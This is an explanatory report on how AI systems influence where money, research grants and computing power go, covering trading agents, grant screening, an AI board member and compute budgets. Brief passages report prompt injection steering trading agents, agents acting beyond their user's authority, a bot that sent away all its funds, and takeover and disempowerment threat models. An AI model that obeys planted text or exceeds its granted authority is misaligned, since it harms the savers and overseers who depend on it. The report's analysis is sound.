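# How AI systems influence where society's resources go, and how to measure it

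## What it means for an AI system to influence where resources go

Resource allocation is the division of limited money, labour, energy, computing power and public funds among competing uses. Until recently, people did nearly all of it themselves, through markets, governments and custom. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of this work by trading shares, ranking job applicants and screening requests for research money. They also write some of the adverts and briefings that people read before they spend or vote. Their effect on where resources go is hard to judge, because much of what looks like a system's choice was made by the person or company using it. A system that never handles money can also have a large effect if it changes what people with money see or want.

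### How societies set priorities

No single body decides what a society works on. Firms make more of what households buy. Investors and banks back the firms they expect to earn a return, which largely determines which factories and laboratories will exist in ten years. Voters choose governments, which raise taxes and set budgets for hospitals, roads and armies. Social norms influence these choices less visibly, by making some purchases shameful, some careers admirable and some budget lines untouchable.

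*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output in the United States, and that pay for labour made up about 60 per cent for over a century. So ordinary buyers direct most of the economy through their spending, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between explicit and implicit control. People have explicit control when they steer deliberately, for example by voting, choosing one product over another, striking, boycotting a firm or giving to a charity. They have implicit control, even without intending to steer, because institutions depend on them. A government needs people to staff its offices, pay its taxes and serve in its army, and a firm needs people to do its work. An institution that treats those people badly enough loses their work,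 taxes or service, whatever the law says about their rights. Soldiers can also refuse an order, and officials can interpret a harsh rule gently. The evidence that this dependence matters comes partly from "rentier states", governments that live on oil or similar revenue and depend less on taxpayers, which tend to give citizens less say. Norway is an exception, since it was a settled democracy before it found oil and remained one.

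Some researchers discuss this subject as a catastrophic risk because of implicit control. If AI systems did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and guarded the state, institutions could manage without people's cooperation, and people's votes and purchases might then count for less too. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation. They class it as a possible existential catastrophe because the loss could be permanent, and because people who cannot command resources may eventually be unable to feed themselves. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Gradual disempowerment*, considers the problem potentially very important but is very uncertain how likely it is. Its list of objections includes that advanced AI would help people solve the problem, and that some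 loss of influence need not be a catastrophe.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that some of the dynamics that could let AI systems seize power could also let the people who control those systems seize it. Distinguishing these two cases requires more precise terms than "AI influence".

### Direct influence, indirect influence and the power to set the agenda

An AI system has direct influence when it decides where a resource goes, even if someone can object before the decision takes effect. A trading program that sells a pension fund's shares without asking anyone has direct influence over the fund's money.

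An AI system influences resources indirectly when it changes the options, advice, rules or values that people use to decide where resources go. For example, a chatbot might draft a grant proposal that human reviewers then prefer. This may already be happening. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that proposals to the US National Institutes of Health with more chatbot involvement are more likely to win funding. As far as the researchers know, humans judge these proposals. The researchers can only speculate about the reason, but one suggestion is that reviewers reward incremental, feasible projects and chatbots help applicants fit that template. Applicants who rely on chatbots may also differ in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show how much the chatbots themselves affect the odds of funding.

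An AI system has delegated authority when a person or institution has given it the power to make decisions and could in principle take that power back. For example, a city delegates authority to software when it lets the software assign public housing. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) call such allocations "acts of rule" and ask who authorised them. In practice, the city may find the authority hard to take back if it has let its housing officers go.

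Another form of influence is agenda control, the power over which options reach the people who make the final choice. An assistant that cuts forty suppliers to three before the manager sees any of them has agenda control over the purchase, even though the manager still chooses freely among the three. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), by two researchers at the American policy institute RAND, treats agenda control as one way that people could lose control over collective decisions, alongside removing people from the deciding group and adding AI systems to it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes agenda control as the most subtle of the three, because nobody notices an option that never appeared.

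The last term, counterfactual influence, does the most to separate a system's influence from its owner's. It is how much the outcome would differ if another decider with the same instructions replaced the AI system. If one lending model approves a bakery's loan and another, following the same bank policy, would refuse it, the first model has counterfactual influence over that loan. The bank's policy is the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the model. Formal measures of influence build on this comparison.

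How much an AI system influences where resources go depends on what would replace it, since another model, a person and a simple rule may each give a different result. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder of research, plans a trial that will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made, according to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*.

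### Using AI, and living under someone else's

A traveller who asks a chatbot for the cheapest flight to Lisbon is using AI. If the chatbot favours one airline because of a quirk of its training, it influences her. If the company that runs the chatbot has sold that airline the top place in the answer, the company is exercising power over her through the chatbot, though she might see the same conversation in all three cases.

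The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), distinguishes AI systems that have power from those that are only tools. He defines power over someone as, at minimum, the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. A system that only applies pre-programmed rules may be just a tool, in which case the power belongs to whoever put it in place. Lazar thinks a system itself very likely has power when it can substantially affect people, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. In his view, this does not depend on whether the system is conscious or morally responsible.

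In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency, cancelled grants worth over $100 million. The lead investigators, who came from the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, admitted to using ChatGPT to look for grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. The government described ChatGPT as an "intermediary step", but Judge Colleen McMahon rejected that. She found that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, according to SDNY Blog's *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected*. DOGE governed the grant-holders through ChatGPT even though OpenAI owns it.

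That settles who is responsible for the policy, but not entirely what the model contributed. DOGE gave ChatGPT cursory descriptions of each grant and, the judge found, did not meaningfully review the reasons it returned. For a borderline project, ChatGPT's classification of a few lines of text could have determined whether a scholar kept the money, and another model might have classified the project differently. So a model can have counterfactual influence over particular grants even when people bear all of the responsibility.

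Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that certain advanced AI systems already act as centres of power in their own right, and that the law should treat them as a fourth kind of societal actor beside people, the state and enterprises. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and they separate the entity that sets a goal from the system it deploys to achieve it. Control is then always relative to somebody, so a ministry can keep it while the citizens it serves lose it. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance when automation disrupts a supply chain that nobody then directs. The "fourth actor" label seems too coarse for describing allocation, and particular cases are more informative, because the same model can be a tool in one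 office and closer to a decision-maker in another.

### Four hard cases

An index fund that holds every company on a list, each in proportion to its market value, moves a great deal of money without anyone approving each trade. The software has little influence over where that money goes, despite the volume it trades, because another program with the same rule would buy the same shares at nearly the same moment. The firm that draws up the index and the savers who chose the fund make the real decisions. Whether the software counts as "AI" hardly matters here, and Lazar makes the same point about the label in general. The software would have more influence only if the managers let a model pick a sample of the index or time the trades, because the rule doesn't settle those choices.

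When an election campaign buys AI-made adverts, the campaign chooses the message, the audience and how much to spend. Another image or text generator given the same brief would produce a somewhat different advert. That would not change the result in most races, but it might in a close one. Lazar notes that shifting each voter by a fraction of a per cent can add up to a large effect when the electorate is evenly divided, so a slightly more persuasive model could matter even though no single voter would notice. Without any AI, the campaign might afford ten adverts instead of a thousand, but that difference measures how much cheap production helps the campaign, and we learn little from it about the model. The platform's algorithm that selects who sees the advert may matter more than the model that made it.

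The best evidence that AI systems influence where resources go comes from grant shortlisting, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses algorithms to identify biomedical proposals that look unlikely to succeed. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the software suggests removals and a person decides. In the 2025 round, according to Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications. Two human reviewers restored 46 of those, an override rate (the share of recommendations that the responsible people reject) of 38 per cent. The other 76 never reached the specialists, who considered 638 proposals, of which the foundation funded 34. If the 76 had been as good as the rest, about four of them would have won,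 but they were probably weaker, since two people had agreed with the software. The algorithms therefore had a small effect on who received money that year, perhaps changing a few of the 34 grants, but a much larger effect on which proposals the specialists read.

Human judgement is also an unreliable baseline. In the foundation's 2020 round, proposals moved an average of almost four places out of twelve between the remote reviews and the final interviews. Stanford Impact Labs, which funds social research, had the same difficulty when it tested AI for shortlisting. Its system compared proposals in pairs more than a thousand times. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that the system matched generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals the organisation eventually funded, but recommended a slightly different shortlist. Nobody has an objective list against which to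 judge the two shortlists. As Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge, a model can also match human scores by repeating human biases, so agreement with past reviewers is limited evidence of good judgement.

Which model does the screening may matter as well, and the clearest hint of this comes from hiring. *What if AI prefers CVs written by AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that in simulated recruitment for 24 jobs, candidates whose CVs were written by the same language model the recruiter used were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than candidates with human-written CVs. If the model favours its own prose rather than polished prose in general, changing the recruiter's model would change who is shortlisted. In ERR News' *Prorector*, Mari Moora, vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, warns that researchers may start tailoring their proposals to suit the algorithm.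 A funder's choice of model would then affect what scientists propose as well as which proposals are funded.

The model matters most when an agent has its own budget. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Suppose a company gives one €50,000 and tells it to raise sales at an online shop. The instruction leaves open whether to cut prices, buy adverts, change suppliers or hire a designer, and two models could reasonably spend the money in different places. Replacing the model would very probably change the outcome, and the vaguer the instruction, the bigger the change. The agent's authority is still delegated, because the company can close the account. Whether the agent also has power in Lazar's sense depends on whether anyone at the company can read the ledger and step in before the money is spent. In the terms of Chin and colleagues,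 the company might keep control of the overall goal but lose control of the smaller goals within it.

If the same agent is given the same €50,000 but told to reorder printer paper from the cheapest approved supplier, it is like the index fund, spending money by a rule that someone else chose. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the scale of unsupervised AI spending, but that measure would count the €50,000 the same way in both cases.

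## Investment: AI systems that move, manage and hold money

An agent that invests someone's savings has a budget and an instruction, like the agent running the online shop. Its influence depends on how the instruction is worded and how many later decisions the saver still makes.

### One investment, step by step

Suppose Ana moves $2,000 into a separate account at her brokerage, the firm that buys and sells shares for her, and connects an AI agent to it to invest in companies that make computer chips. The American brokerage Robinhood (2026) gave almost the same example when it opened its accounts to customers' own agents in May. In Robinhood's example, the agent builds a portfolio, watches for new companies and rebalances at regular intervals.

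Ana starts with the mandate, the instruction that sets out what the money is for and what the agent may do with it. She decides how much to put in, what the agent may buy and how much she can bear to lose. If she writes "invest in chip makers", the agent decides whether a firm that builds chip-making machines counts, how many companies to invest in and how much to keep in cash. If she names ten companies and asks for equal amounts in each, the agent has almost nothing left to decide and works like an index fund.

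The agent then gathers data. It can analyse Ana's holdings across all her Robinhood accounts, according to The Information, and Robinhood has been giving agents more data, including company earnings and technical indicators. Ana chooses the model, but she has no say over what it learned in training and is unlikely to read everything it reads before a trade. Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, raised this in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share trading. They asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on invented facts, social media rumours or "prompt injection", text that an outsider plants to steer a model.

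Next the agent proposes a trade, such as selling a third of one holding to buy shares in another company. Dozens of companies may fit the mandate, but Ana sees only the one the agent picked. The agent therefore has agenda control over her portfolio even if she checks every order.

The approval rule determines whether the proposal becomes an order. At launch, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders with customers "when appropriate". *Put institutional power to work*, a later Robinhood product page, describes approval of each trade as the default, but does not specify whether this covers agents that customers connect from outside the app. Customers can also let the agent trade without asking for approval.

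The brokerage then executes the order. Robinhood charges no commission on shares and earns money from the trading firms and exchanges it sends customers' orders to. Ana has little influence over this step, and never had much. The brokerage, rather than the agent, has influence here, because it earns from orders and so has a reason to welcome an agent that trades often, whether or not the trading makes Ana richer.

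Finally, Ana reviews the results. She gets a phone notification for each trade, can see her gains and losses in the app, and can disconnect the agent with one tap. If a trade looks wrong, Robinhood's support staff can compare her instructions with what the agent did. She cannot undo the trade, but she can rewrite the mandate, withdraw the money or add more. If she looks only at the profit, she learns little about why the agent chose its investments, so she has little new information to help her write the next mandate.

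### Advice, approval and trading alone

An AI adviser recommends a trade and leaves Ana to place the order. An agent that needs approval prepares the order and waits for her. In both cases no trade happens unless she acts, but the agent lets her agree with one tap, while checking the trade takes as long as before. An agent that trades without approval places the order unless she intervenes, and she may first hear of it from the notification.

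If an investor approves every trade an AI agent proposes for a year, she ends up with the same portfolio as if the agent had traded alone. The approval rule has given her only the chance to refuse. The share of proposals she rejects is a better measure of who is deciding than the app's approval setting, but a low share could mean either that she has stopped reading the proposals or that the agent has learned what she wants.

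Composer, which the American financial company SoFi launched in June 2026, does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. AI can help a customer generate a strategy, but the customer sets the trading rules in advance and can test them on past prices before switching them on. The AI system influences only the design of the strategy, because the rules then determine every trade.

### Savers' agents in 2026

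All of this became an ordinary retail product within about four months. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) dates the first agents at Public, another American brokerage, to 31 March, those at Robinhood to 27 May and those at the crypto exchange Coinbase to 11 June. The trading platform Moomoo opened to agents in April, and Webull has a similar feature.

Some early users are enthusiasts with elaborate set-ups. A Hindustan Times report, first published in the Wall Street Journal, describes Colin Edsman, a hairstylist and stay-at-home father who runs several Claude agents from his laptop. One scans the market for promising shares, another checks his open positions before the close and another writes a weekly report. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor, uses a Codex agent to look for large options trades that probably come from institutions and copy the ones it scores highly. He turned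 $3,000 into $8,000 in a few months. Stories like his are weak evidence about the typical account, since people who lost money have less reason to talk to a reporter.

Neil McDonald, Moomoo's US chief executive, estimates that agents could execute about 20 per cent of the platform's trading volume by the end of 2026. He has a product to sell, and his forecast covers only one brokerage. It also measures trades rather than money, and the amount of money appears to be much smaller.

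AI agents hold a small share of the money on Robinhood's platform. Customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, when the company had 27.7 million customers. By its September summit the number had passed 150,000, and agents were using Robinhood's tools nearly 30 million times a day, according to finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026). That is about 200 uses per account per day. In late October those accounts held just over $250 million of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), which covers the company's earnings call. That is about six cents of every hundred dollars.

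The average agent account held perhaps $1,700, compared with roughly $13,000 for the average Robinhood customer. An older automated investing service, which manages portfolios for a percentage fee, had already attracted $1.6 billion by April. A Robinhood vice president told The Information in July that customers were mostly using the agent accounts to experiment, for example by setting one agent against another, and that some seemed to use them mainly for research. Growth since then has been quick, and Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said adoption was accelerating. Still, very few savers in 2026 had trusted an agent with money they could not afford to lose.

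### Professional managers and the JPMorgan test

Professional managers entrust larger sums to AI systems, with more people involved. In July 2024 the hedge fund firm Bridgewater started a fund that uses machine learning as the primary basis of its decisions. Basak (2024) reported that it opened with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients, under Greg Jensen, one of the firm's chief investment officers. By the end of 2025 the fund had grown to $5 billion, out of about $92 billion that Bridgewater managed, and had returned 11.9 per cent for the year, according to the journalist Sen. The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose about 17 per cent over nearly the same period, and Bridgewater's Pure Alpha fund gained 33 per cent. One year is too short to judge the model, and the funds take different risks.

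Responsibility at Bridgewater is fairly easy to trace, since the clients chose the fund and Jensen runs it. It is harder for outsiders to see how much the model adds. Funds also describe quite different uses of AI in the same words. The economists Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu combined investment advisers' regulatory filings, job advertisements and descriptions of fund strategies. According to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, they wanted to distinguish funds that use AI in investment decisions from those that use it for research support or to run their offices more efficiently.

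One public test of AI systems as allocators came from JPMorgan Chase in July 2026. Strategists led by Thomas Salopek built eight agents on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, NDTV Profit reports. Each agent used growth and inflation to judge which of four "regimes" the economy was in, then divided a portfolio between shares and bonds. The regimes were Goldilocks (healthy growth with mild inflation), reflation (growth and prices rising together), stagflation (prices rising while growth stalls) and risk-off (weak growth, with investors moving to safer assets). For instance, an agent would hold more shares when growth was strong and more bonds as the outlook worsened.

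The strategists then tested the agents on the past two decades of market history against a 60/40 portfolio, the usual benchmark for a cautious investor, which holds 60 per cent in shares and 40 per cent in bonds. The best agent returned 0.7 percentage points a year more than the portfolio, with smaller swings in value. All eight agents beat 60/40 once the strategists adjusted for risk, and they also beat the bank's own rules-based model for identifying regimes.

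If a 60/40 portfolio had returned 7 per cent a year, $100 would have grown to about $387 over twenty years, and an extra 0.7 points a year would have made it about $441. But the gain in any one year is small, and fees or trading costs could cancel much of it. The 0.7 points also come from the best of eight agents, and a best performer picked afterwards has usually been partly lucky. Part of the gain may come from switching between regimes at all, which the bank's older model did without a language model. Comparing the agents with that older model therefore better shows what the AI systems contributed.

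The bank had a more basic reason for caution, which was that a language model's training data may include what happened in the period being tested. A backtest replays a strategy on old prices, but the model has been trained on text written after those prices were recorded. For an agent choosing between shares and bonds for September 2008, that text may include hundreds of accounts of the crash that followed. The strategists warned against trusting the "in-sample, overly confident answers of AI", meaning answers about data that the model has in effect already seen. They also thought that an agent needs a sound allocation process around it and cannot supply the expertise itself. In their experiment, people had set the regimes, the permitted assets and the yardstick. Salopek's team was enthusiastic about the possibilities but still "wary" of handing the decision over.

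A live trial would remove the problem of hindsight but would take years to produce results. It would also show what happens to prices when many investors follow similar agents at once, which the backtest could not show.

### Money inside firms

Most of the money a firm allocates goes to suppliers, borrowers, staff and new buildings rather than through a stock exchange, and AI systems can influence each of these allocations at a different point.

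Lending has gone furthest in letting AI systems make decisions rather than only advise on them. Banks and insurers now automate parts of underwriting (deciding whom to lend to or insure, and on what terms) that used to require people to read documents and apply policy. Mills (2026), in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, interviewed Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells software for such decisions. He explained that an agent handling an insurance claim might extract the facts from the documents and match them to the customer's cover, after which the insurer applies its fixed rules. Routine claims then go through automatically and unusual ones go to a person. A bank can also use a fixed rule to refuse loans in a certain country. The agent influences decisions through how it interprets the information, for example whether it treats a shop's irregular takings as seasonal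 or as a sign of trouble.

Firms usually start by letting the agent handle a narrow group of simple cases, then add more as it proves accurate. Wehmeyer warns that managers may be tempted to watch the share of cases handled without a person, which is a poor measure because it can rise while the system approves bad loans. He prefers to track approval and decline rates over time, along with how often staff correct the agent. Taktile makes money by selling control over such systems, so his emphasis is unsurprising, but his reasoning is sound because the automation rate improves immediately, while a bad loan takes months or years to go unpaid.

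When firms choose suppliers or hire people, AI more often influences the choice through the shortlist, as with the purchasing assistant and the simulated recruitment described earlier. Capital budgets, which set out the factories, products or takeovers a firm will pay for, are different because senior managers or the board generally decide on large projects. If a finance team uses a model to forecast the returns on five projects, the model influences how the projects are ranked, even if every director believes that the board made the choice. In one case, though, an AI system has its own vote.

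### A seat on the board

On 26 September 2025, an AI system called SKAI joined the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund. The fund has $81 billion in assets, according to UNN's *AI model becomes a member of the board of directors*. The government is its only shareholder and elects its directors, and the prime minister chairs the board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a digital independent member with voting rights, which analyses the board's decisions since 2008, regulations and other documents. SKAI is built on a Kazakh language model and runs in a closed system on a supercomputer in Kazakhstan.

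*AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) lists the board powers that matter most to investors. The board sets the price of new shares and decides on buying back the fund's securities. It also decides whether to put a quarter or more of the fund's assets into another entity, whether to buy or sell stakes of 10 per cent or more in other companies, and on what terms to borrow sums worth 1 per cent or more of the fund's equity. SKAI can in principle vote on all of these decisions.

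SKAI's vote would seldom decide the outcome, though. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members, separately from the four independent directors. If the board decides by simple majority, five votes carry a motion, and SKAI's vote changes the result only when the other seven members split four to three. The government can also replace any director whose votes it dislikes. The fund counted 21 board meetings and 79 matters in 2025, most of them probably before SKAI joined. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* reports that the first meeting in which SKAI took part considered the fund's results over nine months and the president's instructions on infrastructure projects.

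The vote's legal standing is also in doubt. Kazakh law on joint-stock companies allows only human beings to be directors. The fund has pointed to a special law under which its sole shareholder elects the board, but Ospanov replies that this law covers who elects directors and sets no separate rule on who is eligible. Directors also may not delegate their duties, yet people have to load SKAI's documents, configure it and, when the board votes by post, presumably sign its ballot. Under the joint-stock company law, a director who voted against a decision or missed the meeting can challenge it in court if the board broke the required procedure. Ospanov therefore advises investors to ask for a written promise of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision in which SKAI took part.

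SKAI's analysis may well matter more than its vote. The other directors can read it before they decide, and they are unlikely to remember every board decision since 2008. If so, SKAI would in practice be an influential adviser whose vote is largely ceremonial. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi openly gave an AI system called Aiden Insight an advisory role, as a board observer that follows the discussion and offers data and proposals.

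### Trading it, managing it, owning it

Trading volume, assets managed and assets owned measure different degrees of influence, and people easily mistake one for another. Volume counts every purchase and sale, so the same dollar can appear in it many times. Robinhood (2026) reported that in October 2026 customers traded $325 billion of shares on a platform holding $383 billion. Agents with $250 million would have to turn over their entire balance about 260 times in the month, or twelve times each trading day, to account for a fifth of that trading. So if agents do 20 per cent of a brokerage's trading, they could hold a good deal of its customers' money, or hold very little and trade it very often. Heavy trading can move prices for a while, but an agent that buys a company's shares at 10 a.m. and sells them at noon has not changed who finances the company.

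Managing money has a longer-lasting effect than moving it, because the manager decides which companies investors hold from month to month, though the client can still take the money back. An owner has no client who can do that, so it can spend, lend or keep the money and use the income to buy more assets. If AI systems came to own wealth, the amount they controlled could grow without anyone choosing to entrust them with more.

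At present, the law almost everywhere allows only human beings and legal persons, such as companies and states, to own property. An AI system is neither, so the shares that an agent buys with Ana's $2,000 belong to Ana. Ospanov likewise notes that SKAI has no legal capacity and cannot be liable for anything.

The American law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a way round the rule. Someone sets up a limited liability company, which can own property and sign contracts in its own name, and writes into its operating agreement that the company will do whatever a piece of software decides. The founder then resigns as its only member. This leaves the company with no human members, and the software in effect controls its property. However, many state laws dissolve a company that stays without members for a set period, which is 90 days under a widely used model statute. Bayern thinks careful drafting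 can avoid this, but other lawyers doubt that courts would allow it.

State legislatures have mostly focused on preventing AI systems from being recognized as legal persons. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying personhood to AI systems, animals and inanimate objects. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 went further and sought to bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors. A ban on AI personhood alone may not stop Bayern's scheme, because the owner there is the company, which is already a legal person.

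An AI system that has a crypto wallet's private key, the secret code that authorises payments, can spend what is in the wallet, because the network does not check whether the key holder is human. On 22 February 2026 an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger on the social network X and instead sent its entire holdings, worth about a quarter of a million dollars according to the bot. Finder's *What happens to your money* reports that an OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". The bot possessed the money but had no legal claim to it. If its builder had died or lost access, the bot could have kept spending and nobody could have stopped it, which in practice is close to ownership.

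### The limits, and where they fail

Brokerages restrict what their customers' agents can do mainly through separate accounts, caps and approvals. They limit their own exposure through the terms customers accept, which Finder compared across the main platforms.

| Platform | Limits on the agent | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Separate account, notice of each trade, off switch | Customer assumes all risk |
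| Public | Customer approves each agent before it starts | Customer alone judges whether the strategy is suitable |
| SoFi (Composer) | Customer sets the rules and can test them on past data | Customer makes the ultimate decision on every trade |
| Coinbase for Agents | Separate sub-account, caps on capital and trade size, permitted assets | Customer takes full responsibility |
| Webull | Connects to the main account, with no separate one described | Customer alone must check orders; Webull accepts no liability |

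A spending cap is the most dependable of these, since it works even if the agent misreads an instruction while Ana is asleep. It limits how much she can lose but doesn't affect what the agent chooses below the limit. It also doesn't help with herding, which can't be detected from a single account. If thousands of agents draw on similar data and reach the same conclusion, they may all sell at once, each within its cap. Something like this happened without language models in 2007, when several computer-driven funds rushed to sell at the same time and suffered deep losses. Foster and Sherman asked the SEC whether it had evaluated this kind of herding. A private crypto wallet has only the limits its builder included.

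Approval rules depend on the approver's attention, so they work well for an agent that proposes two trades a month and badly for one that proposes forty a day. Wehmeyer wants reviewers to see what information an agent used and how it reached its conclusion, so that they don't approve its proposals without checking them. He worries most about errors that look right. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, from FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokerages, lists as risks agents that act without human approval or beyond their user's intended authority. It adds that complicated chains of reasoning can make outcomes difficult to trace. This weakens review after a trade as well as approval before it.

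Liability is the weakest of the limits, because the parties best able to prevent an error bear little of its cost. Every platform in Finder's comparison leaves the investment risk with the customer. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, the American insurer of brokerage accounts, replaces up to $500,000 of missing assets when a brokerage fails, but it does not compensate anyone for a bad trade. FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, said in October that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. Yet Robinhood treats the agents that customers connect as third-party tools, which it says it does not control, supervise or audit. Both positions can be true at once, in which case nobody with a legal duty is supervising the agent.

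Foster and Sherman asked the SEC 13 questions about the gap. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent releases the brokerage from any of its duties, when an AI developer would have to register as an investment adviser, and whether Congress needs to pass a new law. They wanted answers by 31 July 2026. As of late August, Finder knew of no public reply.

A licensed service in Sweden shows how the gap can be closed, though small savers may be left out. Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* describes Avanza Sigma, in which an algorithm picks individual shares according to the client's chosen strategy. Because Avanza is a licensed firm, it has to assess whether the service suits the client, deal with complaints and answer for what the algorithm does. A Swede who builds her own agent to pick shares has none of these protections, and the financial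 regulator has no duty to supervise the agent. Sigma requires at least a million kronor. Nordnet, a rival, offers a cheaper licensed service, but it invests only in exchange-traded funds, so a small saver who wants software to choose individual shares may well end up using an unsupervised agent.

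## Computing power: who decides what the chips are used for

The agent that trades Ana's shares runs on chips in a data centre. While those chips are running the agent, they cannot train a new model or run a scientist's experiment. Compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, therefore has to be allocated, like money or land. AI companies also use it to build new systems, so whoever allocates compute this year helps decide which AI systems will exist next year.

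### A resource nobody can copy

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why chips are easier to control than ideas or data. Anyone can copy a published algorithm almost for free, but a chip can do only so much work in an hour, so two projects cannot use the same capacity at once. Whoever holds the chip can shut others out, if necessary by unplugging it. Officials can count chips and measure how fast they run. Very few companies supply them. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced chips to other firms' designs, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

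Compute was scarce in 2026. The cost of a one-year rental contract for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, rose 60 per cent in a year, according to a SemiAnalysis figure in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. In June, the research group Epoch AI reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), that demand for tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) appeared to be growing much faster than supply. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects the world to have too little compute to meet demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. He has an interest in that forecast because OpenAI is spending heavily on data centres. Some companies nevertheless have capacity to spare, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

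The final training run of a released model uses only a small part of the compute that goes into developing it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that the final training runs of the models it released took roughly a tenth of that. The share was about 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. An idea that gets no chips for testing is therefore unlikely to reach a released model.

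People usually make several decisions before a chip does any work. Someone buys or rents it, someone divides the company's capacity among customers, research and training, and someone approves the experiment or task. If an agent does the task, another decision is how much compute it may use before it has to stop.

### Buying the chips

The companies that use the most compute often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The uncertainty ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap heavily, so DeepMind may have been using more. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch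 AI puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10 to 15 per cent, and thinks that the five leading developers together probably use less than half.

Executives and investors make these purchases. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, spends 30 to 40 per cent of his time on compute, according to Observer's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar and Anthropic's Krishna Rao Are Racing For Compute* (2026). He risks wasting money if he buys too much and turning customers away if he buys too little. He also has to guess well in advance, because suppliers increasingly insist on multi-year contracts. A contract he signs in 2026 limits what people and AI agents at the company can allocate in 2028.

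Electricity use shows how much people have already decided to devote to AI. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). They used about 485 in 2025 (Enlit World, April). AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase, or nearly 400 terawatt-hours. That is about 9 per cent of the 4,178 terawatt-hours of electricity that the United States generated in 2023, according to *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026).

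The agency expects slow grid connections and equipment shortages to limit the growth, and developers will not build every project they have planned. More efficient models may not reduce the total. Litowitz and colleagues compare cheap tokens to the fuel-efficient steam engine, which raised England's coal consumption because it made coal worth burning in industries that had never used it. Companies order the data centres, lenders finance them and officials grant the permits, so all of this can happen without an AI system choosing anything.

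### Dividing them up

OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference (running finished models for users) in 2025, after research had taken the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40. The categories are becoming harder to separate. Muppidi reported for The Information that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's data centre team, said its models are now ideally generating answers and training all the time.

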